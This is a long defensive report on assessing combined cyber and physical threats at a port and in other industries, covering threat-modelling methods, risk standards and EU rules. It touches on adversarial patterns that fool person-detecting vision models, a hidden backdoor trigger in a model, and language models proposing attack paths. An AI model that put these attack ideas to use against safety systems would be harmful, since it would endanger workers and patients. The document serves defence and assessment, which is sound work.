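*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article published by the laboratory, reports more than 35 training and security engagements with large US utilities and defence sites, but gives no measurements of how much safer the utilities and sites became. Curtis St. Michel, one of the method's creators, says in the article that his team began with ordinary cybersecurity terms but needed a new vocabulary because the risks were very different. He says the nearest model in engineering was safety culture.

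The survey by Hatami and colleagues offers more help with choosing defences and keeping them up to date. Its six-phase framework, SENTINEL, was designed for AI agents in cyber-physical systems:

1. Describe the system's timing, computing resources, trust relationships and possible consequences.
2. List the threats and rate each for likelihood, impact, difficulty of detection and cost of mitigation.
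3. Reject defences that are too slow or need too much computing power, then rank the rest.
4. Arrange the chosen defences in layers.
5. Test them in a laboratory or simulation, then in a limited part of the real system.
6. Monitor them and update them when conditions change.

The third phase is a useful addition to CCE, because a defence that works in an office may be too slow for a relay or a brake. But the four ratings do not account for the delay a door provides or the time a guard takes to arrive. The port's false video and blocked road would be separate entries in SENTINEL's list, and nothing in the ratings would prompt an assessor to combine them.

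### A procedure from losses to retesting

No single method above covers everything from a forged work order to a guard's travel time. The following procedure, also a synthesis, puts their most useful parts in order:

1. List the losses the owner can't accept, and keep deaths and injuries separate from financial losses.
2. Draw one diagram of the control loops, networks, fences, doors and guards' routes. Beside each safeguard, note the power supply, network, passwords, suppliers and people it depends on.
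3. Use STPA-Sec to work out which commands and conditions could lead to each loss.
4. Describe the adversaries in one design basis threat that includes their physical tools, cyber skills and help from insiders. List any AI agent with authority over equipment as a separate threat source, and date every assumption about AI.
5. Examine each trust boundary that could lead to a loss. Use STRIDE and the threat catalogues for the digital parts, and walk round the site to find the others. Write one common record for each event.
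6. Connect two records wherever the effect of one creates an opportunity for the other. Include what staff do after a fault or an alarm.
7. Calculate the effect of each event alone, of each pair, and of each shared dependency failing.
8. Choose the safeguards. Try first to make the harm physically impossible, then separate the safeguards that fail badly together, then improve detection. Check that each new safeguard leaves the machinery in a safe state.
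9. Test the most dangerous paths in a tabletop exercise, and measure the most uncertain numbers on site.
10. Record the remaining risk, who accepted it and what would trigger a review. Retest after any change to the equipment, the guards' routine or the assumptions about adversaries.

The ninth step can change the results of the seventh. The port could park a few vehicles across the guards' road on a quiet night and time the detour. If the detour took 25 seconds instead of 60, the guards would arrive 205 seconds after the door alarm, just in time. The blocked road would then have no effect on P_E as long as those times held.

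A tabletop exercise doesn't need many people. Evans and colleagues used an attack team, a defence team and a team of referees. Each team had one cybersecurity specialist and one physical protection specialist, and a seventh person ran the software. The attackers and defenders took turns in the room with the referees, so neither side could hear the other's plans. The port could copy this arrangement with its own staff and a few outsiders.

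For the last step, Hatami and colleagues suggest an update when detection accuracy falls, new information about attackers emerges, the system changes, or an incident exposes a gap. The port should also set a fixed date for updates, because an attack that nobody notices won't trigger one.

The finished assessment needs protection too, because an attacker could learn from it which two weaknesses to combine. Idaho National Laboratory's guide warns that facts that seem unimportant separately can reveal a target when someone collects them in one place. The port should therefore give a contractor who repairs the cameras only the records about cameras.

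### False precision

A critic could object that a figure such as 0.405 looks like a measurement, although every number behind it is a guess. Hahn takes part of this objection seriously. His team studied only the effects of cyber attacks because they judged that nobody can quantify an attack's likelihood or its chance of success.

The port calculation has the same limit. The 0.45 is the chance of stopping saboteurs after both attacks have worked, and it doesn't show how often both attacks will work.

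The detection figures are still guesses, but the main finding doesn't depend on their exact values. Let f, y and d be the chances that the fence sensor, the yard video and the door sensor each miss the saboteurs. All the useful alarms fail with probability fyd normally, fd with false video, fy with a blocked road and f with both. The increase from the joint attack is therefore larger than the two separate increases together by

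P_N × f(1 − y)(1 − d).

For the port, this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18. None of the terms can be negative, so adding the separate results can never overestimate the joint effect in this model. The size of the error depends on the guesses, though. If the fence sensor missed only 10% of intruders, the error would fall from 0.18 to 0.036.

The port should therefore report P_E as a range. If the fence sensor detects between 30% and 70% of intruders, P_E under both attacks is between 0.27 and 0.63. Even 0.63 is low enough to justify protecting the video and the guards' road, but the range is too wide to help choose between two similar safeguards.

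### Failures that aren't independent

The joint calculation still treats failures as independent, but attackers try to cause several at once. In one scenario that Evans and colleagues ran, the same administrator password worked on all the main switches in the security network, so the attackers could disable several layers of protection together.

Suppose the port's video and yard software each have a 10% chance of being compromised this year. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If one password opens both systems, the chance of both could be as high as 10%. Saboteurs can also wait until both attacks have worked before they climb the fence. The guards would then face the 0.45 case every time, even if it would rarely arise by chance.

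The assessor should treat the loss of each shared dependency as a single event that disables everything relying on it. The list in the second step of the procedure is for this purpose. If one password controls both systems, the assessor should calculate the result of losing it, and the port should give each system its own password.

People can also be a shared dependency. The guard may use the false video to check the fence alarm, see an empty yard and blame a fox. If he dismisses half of the genuine fence alarms for this reason, P_E under both attacks falls from 0.45 to 0.225. The port can prevent this by requiring someone to go and look whenever a fence alarm sounds and the video shows nothing, but guards would then spend much of their time checking alarms set off by foxes.

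A list of dependencies will omit any that nobody has noticed. Exercises may reveal some of these, especially if the attacking team can choose its own targets.

### Too many combinations

The number of combinations to assess jointly can grow quickly. With four systems that either work or don't, Maccarone and colleagues had 16 combinations and ran 9,600 simulated attacks. Twenty such systems would have more than a million combinations.

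Starting the analysis from the losses removes most of this work. Oberhaus describes a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, where the CCE team wanted to know how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. The team narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. Analysts can also save work by skipping the details of the intrusion. *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* describes software for nuclear control systems that simulates sequences of unsafe control actions without simulating the cyber attacks that might cause them. This works for finding dangerous commands, but an owner still needs to study the intrusion to decide where to put a firewall.

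Language models may help suggest attack paths. In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a description of a test power grid with 14 connection points. They compared the models' answers with simulations of cascading failures, which the models never saw. In the best case, the models named the three most critical routers, and the method took 75% to 85% less time than one that used the simulation results. But the complete attack paths matched the reference paths by 48% at most. Newer models would probably do better. Even so, an assessor should use such a tool to propose paths, not to show that no others exist. Results from a 14-point grid are also weak evidence of how the method would perform on a national one.

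Testing only pairs of systems also saves a great deal of work, but it can miss dangerous combinations of three or more. Twenty systems have 190 pairs, which a team could simulate or at least discuss. In Sandia's results, the defenders still won at least 99% of the time when the door sensors were disabled alone or with any one other system. But when the cameras and fence sensors had already failed, losing the door sensors as well reduced the defenders' success rate from 65.2% to 16.8%.

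A reasonable compromise is to test every pair, then add each remaining system to the pairs that did serious damage. For 20 systems, that means 18 extra cases for each dangerous pair. The search would still miss three failures that are harmless in pairs but disastrous together, so the port should also let the attacking team in its exercises choose combinations that the search did not cover.

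## How does one assessment method carry over to different industries?

The port's ten-step procedure would also suit a warehouse, a hospital or a waterworks, but many of the answers would change. Researchers have mostly studied one industry at a time. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) lists separate studies of power grids, cars, remote surgery, factories and firefighting systems, and cites an earlier evaluation which concluded that no single method covers every threat to such systems.

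The system diagram, the common record and the search for attack paths can stay the same, because they describe how a cause leads to an effect. A forged command travels from a radio to a motor in much the same way in a vehicle as in a pump. At each new site, the assessor has to work out the consequence scale, the safe state, the time available to respond and the legal duties again.

Some entries in the common record can also be copied from one site to another. If two sites use the same model and similar cameras, the technique, the false belief and the evidence that the technique works will probably be the same. The assessor needs to check access on site, because a stranger can walk down a hospital corridor more easily than into a fenced pumping station. The assessor also has to work out the physical effect and the consequence from scratch for each site.

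### One vision model in three places

Suppose a company sells three customers the same model for detecting people in camera images, and each customer uses it to stop a machine when somebody gets too close.

| | Warehouse vehicle | Surgical robot | Waterworks pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model misses a person | The vehicle hits a worker | The arm strikes a nurse | A worker touches the turning shaft, if the metal guard is off |
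| If it detects a person who isn't there | Deliveries are late | The operation halts with an instrument inside the patient | Water pressure falls across a district |
| Safe state | Brake and stop | Hold still with little force while the surgeon withdraws the instrument | Start the standby pump, then slow this one |
| Time to restore service | Hours | Seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours, depending on the water in the tanks |

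An attacker could use one printed pattern to hide a person from a camera and another to make the camera detect someone who isn't there. Hiding a person is the greater danger at the warehouse, where a needless stop does little harm. A false detection is probably the greater danger at the waterworks, because a metal guard keeps people off the shaft whatever the camera detects, while a needless stop can lower the water pressure and let dirty groundwater seep into leaking pipes. If the waterworks copied the warehouse's ranking, it would probably defend against the less dangerous pattern first.

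The right alarm threshold differs too. Let p be the probability that a person is present, M the harm if the machine keeps going and hits them, and S the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is better when pM > (1 − p)S, which means when

p > S / (S + M).

If a needless stop is a thousandth as harmful as a missed person, the warehouse vehicle should stop at any probability above about 0.1%. If a needless stop is a quarter as harmful, as it might be during an operation, the threshold is 20%. A supplier that ships one default setting makes this choice for all its customers. The formula assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities, and the owner would have to test this.

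The European Union's Machinery Regulation accounts for machines that shouldn't simply stop. Manufacturers must normally fit an emergency stop, but they are exempt if it wouldn't reduce the risk, and the stop must not create new risks. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, so manufacturers can't assume that a disconnected machine is harmless.

### How each industry rates risk

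**Industrial plants.** IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial automation. Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the communication links between them. The port's vehicle controllers could be one zone and its yard server another, with the radio link as a conduit. The owner then sets a target security level for each:

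| Level | What the zone or conduit must withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack by someone who knows industrial control systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. They rate its impact on road users from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5.

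For medical devices, ISO 14971 combines the probability of harm with its severity. Because data on deliberate attacks are scarce, the US Food and Drug Administration tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer may accept a remaining risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it. That could justify using a surgical robot with a known weakness if surgeons had no better way to operate, whereas a warehouse could hardly justify risking a worker's life for faster deliveries.

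**Electricity.** North America's mandatory CIP standards sort grid control systems into high, medium and low impact, mainly by the size and role of what they control. A 1,500-megawatt power station, for example, is large enough for the medium group. The EU's 2024 cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity also classifies companies by how much disruption an attack on them could cause. Neither classification depends on how likely an attack is. The port's substation would probably be too small for either, although its failure could leave a container hanging above a worker.

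### Translating one threat

Suppose an attacker forges a radio command that raises a yard vehicle's speed limit, which could kill a worker. One of the rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 gives points for everything that makes an attack difficult. The choices below are invented, and the last column assumes that AI reduces the time and expertise the attacker needs.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
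| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 18 | 12 |

A total of 14 to 19 means medium feasibility, and 13 or less means high. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 4 without AI and 5 with it.

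An engineer using IEC 62443 would ask what kind of attacker the radio link has to withstand. Without AI, this attack needs specialist knowledge, so the answer might be level 3. That number doesn't show whether the forged command could kill somebody or only delay a container, even if the owner considered deaths when choosing it. It also leaves out the estimate of a month's work.

The two scales also run in opposite directions. An attack that needs more skill gets a lower risk value in ISO/SAE 21434, but a zone that must withstand more skilled attackers gets a higher security level in IEC 62443. A manager who saw a 4 from one method beside a 3 from the other might wrongly think the two results nearly agreed.

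To account for AI, an assessor using the vehicle method can change two entries and recalculate. In IEC 62443, levels 2 and 3 differ partly in the attacker's knowledge of industrial systems, which AI may now supply. An owner who chose level 2 because specialists seemed unlikely to attack should therefore reconsider that choice.

A translator who worked only from the list of zones and conduits would miss some threats entirely. IEC 62443 uses "conduit" for communication links, for example, so the list would not cover a laser pulse that spoofs a LiDAR. The port should keep the common record as its main document and add each industry's rating to it as a separate entry. If an insurer or regulator wants a different rating, the assessor should work it out from the record, not from another rating.

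### How an average can hide a dangerous machine

A company with sites in several industries may want one score for comparing them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes scoring AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Its example profile for physical agents, such as self-driving vehicles and surgical robots, has the maximum score for autonomy, authority to act, scale of potential harm and irreversibility, but a 1 for "system reach", the number of computer systems the agent can access. The profile's average score is only 1.92.

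The average score for physical agents is lower than the 2.08 for agents that use software tools, such as those that query databases. This order depends on which dimensions the framework includes. Three of the twelve are about data, and without them physical agents would average 2.11 and tool-using agents 2.00.

The framework avoids the worst result by putting any agent with at least one score of 3 in the highest-risk tier. Physical agents therefore end up there despite their average. The average never decides the tier, because an agent can average 1.5 or more only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already rules out the lowest tier.

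A drawback of the rule is that it puts four of the seven agent types in the top tier. One of them, decision support, averages 1.42 and is there only because some of these systems handle regulated data. An owner can tell from the tier that a surgical robot and a system that advises doctors both need care, but not which to fix first.

None of the twelve dimensions measures how badly someone could be hurt. The scale of potential harm runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, so a robot that could kill one patient might score 1. Liu, Saxena and Asthana call their scores illustrative and say the framework currently works best for finance and healthcare. A port or waterworks that used it would need to add a question about injury and let the worst answer determine the result.

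### Which EU rules apply, and when

The three customers of the vision company come under different EU laws. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and changed how they apply to machinery. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Rule | Applies from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Warehouse vehicle |
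| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Warehouse vehicle |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 | Waterworks |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Warehouse vehicle |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, delayed from 2 August 2027 | Surgical robot |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Warehouse vehicle |

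Only the first of these already applies. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have mostly applied since February 2025, but they have little to do with machines that stop for people. Until 20 January, the older Machinery Directive covers new machinery.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the European Commission to delay the regulation's cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the manufacturers put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each machine platform and complained that the technical standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the dangers of remote access were well known and that companies that had done nothing so far wouldn't use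 the extra time.

The manufacturers don't appear to have won a delay. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 27 July, lists none, and in November Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* still gave the start date as 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will therefore have to protect safety-critical software against tampering, record any changes to it and design control systems to withstand foreseeable attacks.

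The July regulation took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission still has to write the AI requirements.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers in limbo until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and nobody can find out why because the forklift kept no record. "Limbo" is a little strong, since the general safety and tampering rules will apply from January. Those rules also require control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep data on safety decisions for a year. But the data are only for an authority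 that is checking compliance, so the driver might still not see them. A buyer could fix this by requiring access to the data in the contract.

**What counts as a safety component.** Under the July regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A supplier could sell the same person detector to the waterworks as a tool for planning staff rounds, and it would fall outside the high-risk rules. If the waterworks later connected it to the pump, the danger would be the same as with a product sold for safety. The assessor should therefore record what the site relies on the model to do, even if the supplier describes a different purpose.

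A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant AI Act date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A waterworks that buys a detector in 2029 needs to know when the first unit was sold, because the purchase date alone doesn't determine which rules apply.

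### When several industries share a supplier

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. That outage was an accident, but an attacker who controlled a shared update service could choose when to cause one.

The warehouse, the hospital and the waterworks might each list the vision company as a dependency and still miss the combined effect of a failure. If a bad update stopped the pumps and the surgical robots on the same morning, the hospital would be short of water while surgeons were finishing operations by hand. Each site's emergency plan might also count on the vision company's engineers, who can't be at all three sites at once. Only the vision company, or an authority that sees all the assessments, is well placed to notice these problems.

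A shared model also lets an attacker rehearse. Someone who wanted to deceive the waterworks' cameras could buy a second-hand warehouse vehicle and test patterns on it without going near the waterworks. The patterns might not work on cameras with a different lens or threshold, but the attacker would have a much better starting point than without the vehicle.

Some industries may learn of a flaw later than others. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The act excludes medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, so the surgical robot's manufacturer may have different deadlines. Some industries will also fix the flaw later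 than others. Huang and colleagues note that owners of cyber-physical systems update them infrequently because a change may affect reliability or safety. The warehouse might install a fix overnight while the hospital spends weeks testing it, and in that time attackers could work out the flaw from the fix.

The supplier can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages, starting where a fault would do the least harm. Suppose an update causes a needless stop about once every 500 hours of use. Fifty warehouse vehicles running 20 hours a day would complete 1,000 hours of use in one day, with about an 86% chance of at least one such stop. The supplier could then withdraw the update before it reached an operating theatre.

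A staged release wouldn't expose a hidden trigger like the one in the Binghamton experiment, because the model would behave normally until somebody used the trigger. It also wouldn't help with a cloud failure that cuts off every customer at once. The hospital and the waterworks therefore need a way to keep working without the model, and each should test that fallback with the supplier's connection unplugged.

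## Do threat models find the threats that matter?

A waterworks' threat model is harder to test than the fallback based on it, because most of the threats in the model may never happen. To test the fallback, the waterworks can unplug its supplier's connection and soon learn whether the fallback works.

A threat model can leave out a real threat, include one that couldn't happen, or rank a minor threat above a deadly one. It can also go out of date, or be right without anyone acting on it. Researchers have mostly measured missing and false threats, usually with students as the analysts.

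### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed. Suppose the port faces 20 real threats and its team lists 10, of which 8 are real. Precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%. A manager who checked the 10 entries would find only 2 mistakes and might think well of the list, although it leaves out 12 real threats.

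In practice, nobody knows exactly how many threats the port faces. Experimenters instead write a reference list of threats for a documented system and mark the analysts' answers against it, so the measured recall is only as accurate as that list.

### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) measured both in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, they asked 57 final-year master's students in computer science to analyse the design of a newspaper's digital publishing system. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams, with a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two experts marked their reports against a published catalogue of STRIDE threats.

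Average precision was 81%, but average recall was only 36%. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, not counting time spent writing them up. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that had login and permission controls. Their precision was 76% and their recall was 31%, and they found 0.5 correct threats an hour.

The averages hide large differences between the first ten teams, as these three show:

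| Team | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 94% | 27% |
| 9 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 53% | 13% |

Team 8 had the highest precision of the ten teams but missed almost three-quarters of the threats. Half of the teams found 25% of the threats or less, and Team 9 raised the average recall considerably. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more, and the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

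The marking scheme limits what these figures mean. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so reporting an original threat would have lowered a team's precision, and overlooking a threat missing from the catalogue wouldn't have lowered its recall. An analyst at the port who noticed that a strict security filter could strand a vehicle on the rail crossing might have lost marks under such a scheme. The 36% mainly measures how thoroughly students worked through a long checklist.

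Later experiments compared the two variants of STRIDE, by element and by interaction. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reported the original experiment, with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated it with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analysed a home-monitoring system.

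| | Precision, by element | Precision, by interaction | Correct threats per team-hour, by element | Correct threats per team-hour, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 58% | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Replication | 40% | 43% | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Part of the fall in precision comes from incomplete answers. At least one team using each variant listed many threats without properly explaining them, and the markers counted those entries as false. The original teams were about twice as large, so the speeds per team don't show which students worked faster.

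Neither experiment found a clear difference between the variants in precision or speed. The original found a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure. The teams differed far more than the variants did. Among the teams that examined each element, precision ranged from 0% to 87%, while the average gap between the variants was three percentage points. The port should probably give more thought to who does the analysis than to which variant they use.

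Experienced analysts may do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention a study that reported very high accuracy for 25 practitioners using a different method. But a list of threats can be accurate and still incomplete, as team 8 showed.

### Attack trees and STPA-Sec

The evidence on other methods is thinner. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases, which are short accounts of how someone could abuse a function. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but the experimenters didn't check whether the threats were correct, so the extra ones may have been mistakes.

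The ballast-tank study described earlier compared what STPA-Sec and STRIDE produced for one ship's system, not how well different groups of people used them. The advice to begin the port's assessment with STPA-Sec therefore rests on an argument about what each method is designed to find, not on a measured gain in recall.

### Do two teams find the same threats?

Three of the student teams analysed the same part of the publishing system, the part for readers and advertisers, but they found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. The two experts who marked the reports disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 entries, so people with security training could apparently agree on whether a threat was valid once a team had written it down.

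Most of the omissions were in two STRIDE categories, information disclosure and denial of service. Scandariato and colleagues looked for a pattern in those omissions and found no particular threat that teams kept missing. That is a reason to have two teams work separately and then merge their lists. If each team found 36% of the threats and their omissions were independent, two teams would together find 59% and three would find 74%. The merged list would also include each team's false threats, and somebody would need time to remove them.

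The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Suppose one team at the port finds 12 valid threats, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so its 10 are perhaps half of a total of 20. The merged list has 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious threats and neither will find those that their shared method doesn't cover.

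### High-priority threats

Recall counts every threat equally. The port could find 19 of its 20 threats and miss the one that kills a worker.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied this problem with 15 practitioners at two vehicle-industry companies. One company analysed a system for updating a truck's software through a phone app, and the other analysed a test rig for self-driving components. At each company, one team used ordinary STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE. In eSTRIDE, analysts rate the assets before they look for threats, then concentrate on the parts of the diagram that handle the most important assets.

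Teams found threats at about the same rate with both methods, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. With only four teams, some of that difference could easily be due to who was on each team. The result is still more relevant to the port than those of the classroom studies, because the participants analysed their own companies' systems.

If analysts rate priorities poorly at the start of eSTRIDE, they can exclude threats without considering them. If the port rated only the integrity of vehicle commands as high priority, its analysts could skip denial of service and so miss the lost "move forward" command that leaves a vehicle on the rail crossing. Tuma and colleagues didn't test the assumption that high-priority threats are always near high-priority assets, though they saw nothing that contradicted it.

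### From findings to changes

There is a little evidence that threat modelling improves what people decide to build. In the third year of the publishing study, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected the rules for checking users' identities, although the assignment had asked for them. Afterwards, they included hard-to-guess credentials, protected connections and time limits on logins. By then they had also spent longer with the system, which may explain part of the improvement.

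The port should also track how many of its findings have led to a completed change, and how long each change took. Even a threat model with 90% recall would leave the yard as dangerous as before if the port never carried out the resulting requirements.

### Methods for cyber-physical systems

The experiments above tested analysts, mostly on ordinary software. The literature on threat modelling for cyber-physical systems consists largely of proposed methods. Huang and colleagues found 449 papers on modelling the security of such systems and kept 32 after removing duplicates and less relevant work. Of these, 19 are about threat modelling, 8 are about attack modelling and 5 are literature reviews.

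Most of the threat modelling papers offer little help with keeping a threat model up to date. Only 2 of the 19 addressed the phases of a system's life, and only 1 addressed how to adapt when attackers change their methods. Four of the 8 papers on attacks addressed changing methods. Updating a threat model is also difficult because many older plants have no accurate inventory of their equipment.

The review doesn't include a count of the methods tested on a working plant, so it can't show exactly how rare such tests are. Judging by their titles, one of the 27 non-review papers uses a hardware testbed for a thermal power station, two build on real incidents, and several others are case studies. A case study can show that analysts can apply a method to a microgrid or an oil installation, but not whether they found the right threats.

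Huang and colleagues say testing is lacking partly because good data on real attacks are hard to obtain and equipment manufacturers are often reluctant to share what they have. The team also proposes a framework that combines threat modelling, attack modelling and monitoring, but leaves its evaluation to future work.

### Threat models written by AI

AI could particularly help with recall, because software can work through a long catalogue without fatigue. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that uses generative AI and current vulnerability data to describe threats in the STRIDE categories and link them to ATT&CK. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats the tool generated with 243 reference threats from 15 case studies.

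The tool's threats were significantly less complex than the experts', as measured by a readability formula. They were also significantly similar in meaning to the experts' threats (p < 0.05), and 85.4% of them matched an ATT&CK technique. None of these results measures recall, which is the share of the 243 threats that the tool found. The p-value shows only that the resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance. The tool also generated about 33 threats for every expert one, which gave it many chances to produce something similar.

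Threats with similar wording can differ in important ways. Cosine similarity, the measure Grofsky used, treats two texts as arrows and compares their directions, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. A simple version counts shared words. "Attacker raises vehicle speed limit" and "attacker lowers vehicle speed limit" have five words each and share four, so they score 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. That is above the AegisShield study's threshold of 0.7, although raising the limit could kill a worker and lowering it would only delay a container. Modern versions compare meaning, but they can still give opposites a high score.

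Even a perfect measure of similarity would sometimes give the wrong score. If the tool found a real threat that the experts had missed, the threat would score badly because it resembled nothing on their list, while a repeat of an expert's mistake would score well. Matching an ATT&CK technique doesn't show that a threat applies to the system either, because a real technique can be impossible on a particular system. Counterfeit GPS signals are a real danger to the port's vehicles but have no close match in ATT&CK.

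The 2026 power-grid study by Elshazly and colleagues compared the models' attack paths with simulated cascading failures, which gave it a firmer reference. A simulation can be wrong too, but its results don't depend on the experts' habits of thought.

Current models would probably write better threats than AegisShield did in 2025, but they would still need a stronger test. The port could describe a fictional yard with 20 planted weaknesses, including some that no catalogue lists. An AI tool and a human team would each analyse it, and an assessor would mark both lists without knowing who wrote which. This would measure both precision and recall, and unlike a published case study, the description couldn't already be in the model's training data. For its real assessment, the port should let people write their own list before they see the tool's, so that they don't simply edit its suggestions.

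### Incidents, red teams and hardware

Real incidents can reveal threats that nobody thought of, whereas a planted weakness tests whether analysts can find one the test's author already had in mind. The port could keep a dated copy of its threat model and check it against every later incident or near miss at similar ports. An incident should count as predicted only if the model listed its source, path and consequence, because an entry such as "someone misuses remote access" would match many different incidents.

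Incidents are a small and biased sample of threats. If the model had predicted 6 of 8 incidents, its recall would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%. Threats that the port has already prevented won't appear among its incidents, so a useful model may look worse than it is. A listed threat that hasn't happened may still be real.

A red team, a group the owner hires to attack the site, can test a threat model before an incident happens. If its members haven't read the model, any successful route that isn't in it is a missed threat. The exercise also shows whether the safeguards work and whether guards react as planned. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the team has limited time and mustn't endanger anyone. A two-week exercise could easily miss the kind of intrusion Huang and colleagues describe, in which two attackers worked for six months and used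 a USB stick to reach an isolated network. They adapted the example from one author's professional experience.

Hardware testbeds are better for finding out what an attack would do to a machine. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated process, so it receives realistic readings and its commands have simulated effects. The port could connect one of its protective relays to a simulated transformer, measure how long a false temperature reading delays the relay, and let the simulated transformer burn out as many times as necessary. The result holds only if the relay has the same settings as the one in the yard and the simulated transformer heats up at a realistic rate.

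Engineers can test the whole machine, including its brakes, by deliberately introducing sensor faults. In a fenced area with nobody inside, they could freeze a vehicle's LiDAR reading, delay it by a second or shift the vehicle's reported position by four metres. They would then record whether the vehicle detected the fault, how far it travelled and whether it reached its safe state. This can expose a false assumption in the threat model, such as an incorrect stopping distance taken from a brochure. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause the fault.

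Random faults are also easier to detect than a coordinated attack. A vehicle that detects every single-sensor fault may still accept several false readings that agree with each other, as the altered pipe meters did. The port's engineers should therefore include some tests that shift the GPS, LiDAR and wheel-speed readings together.
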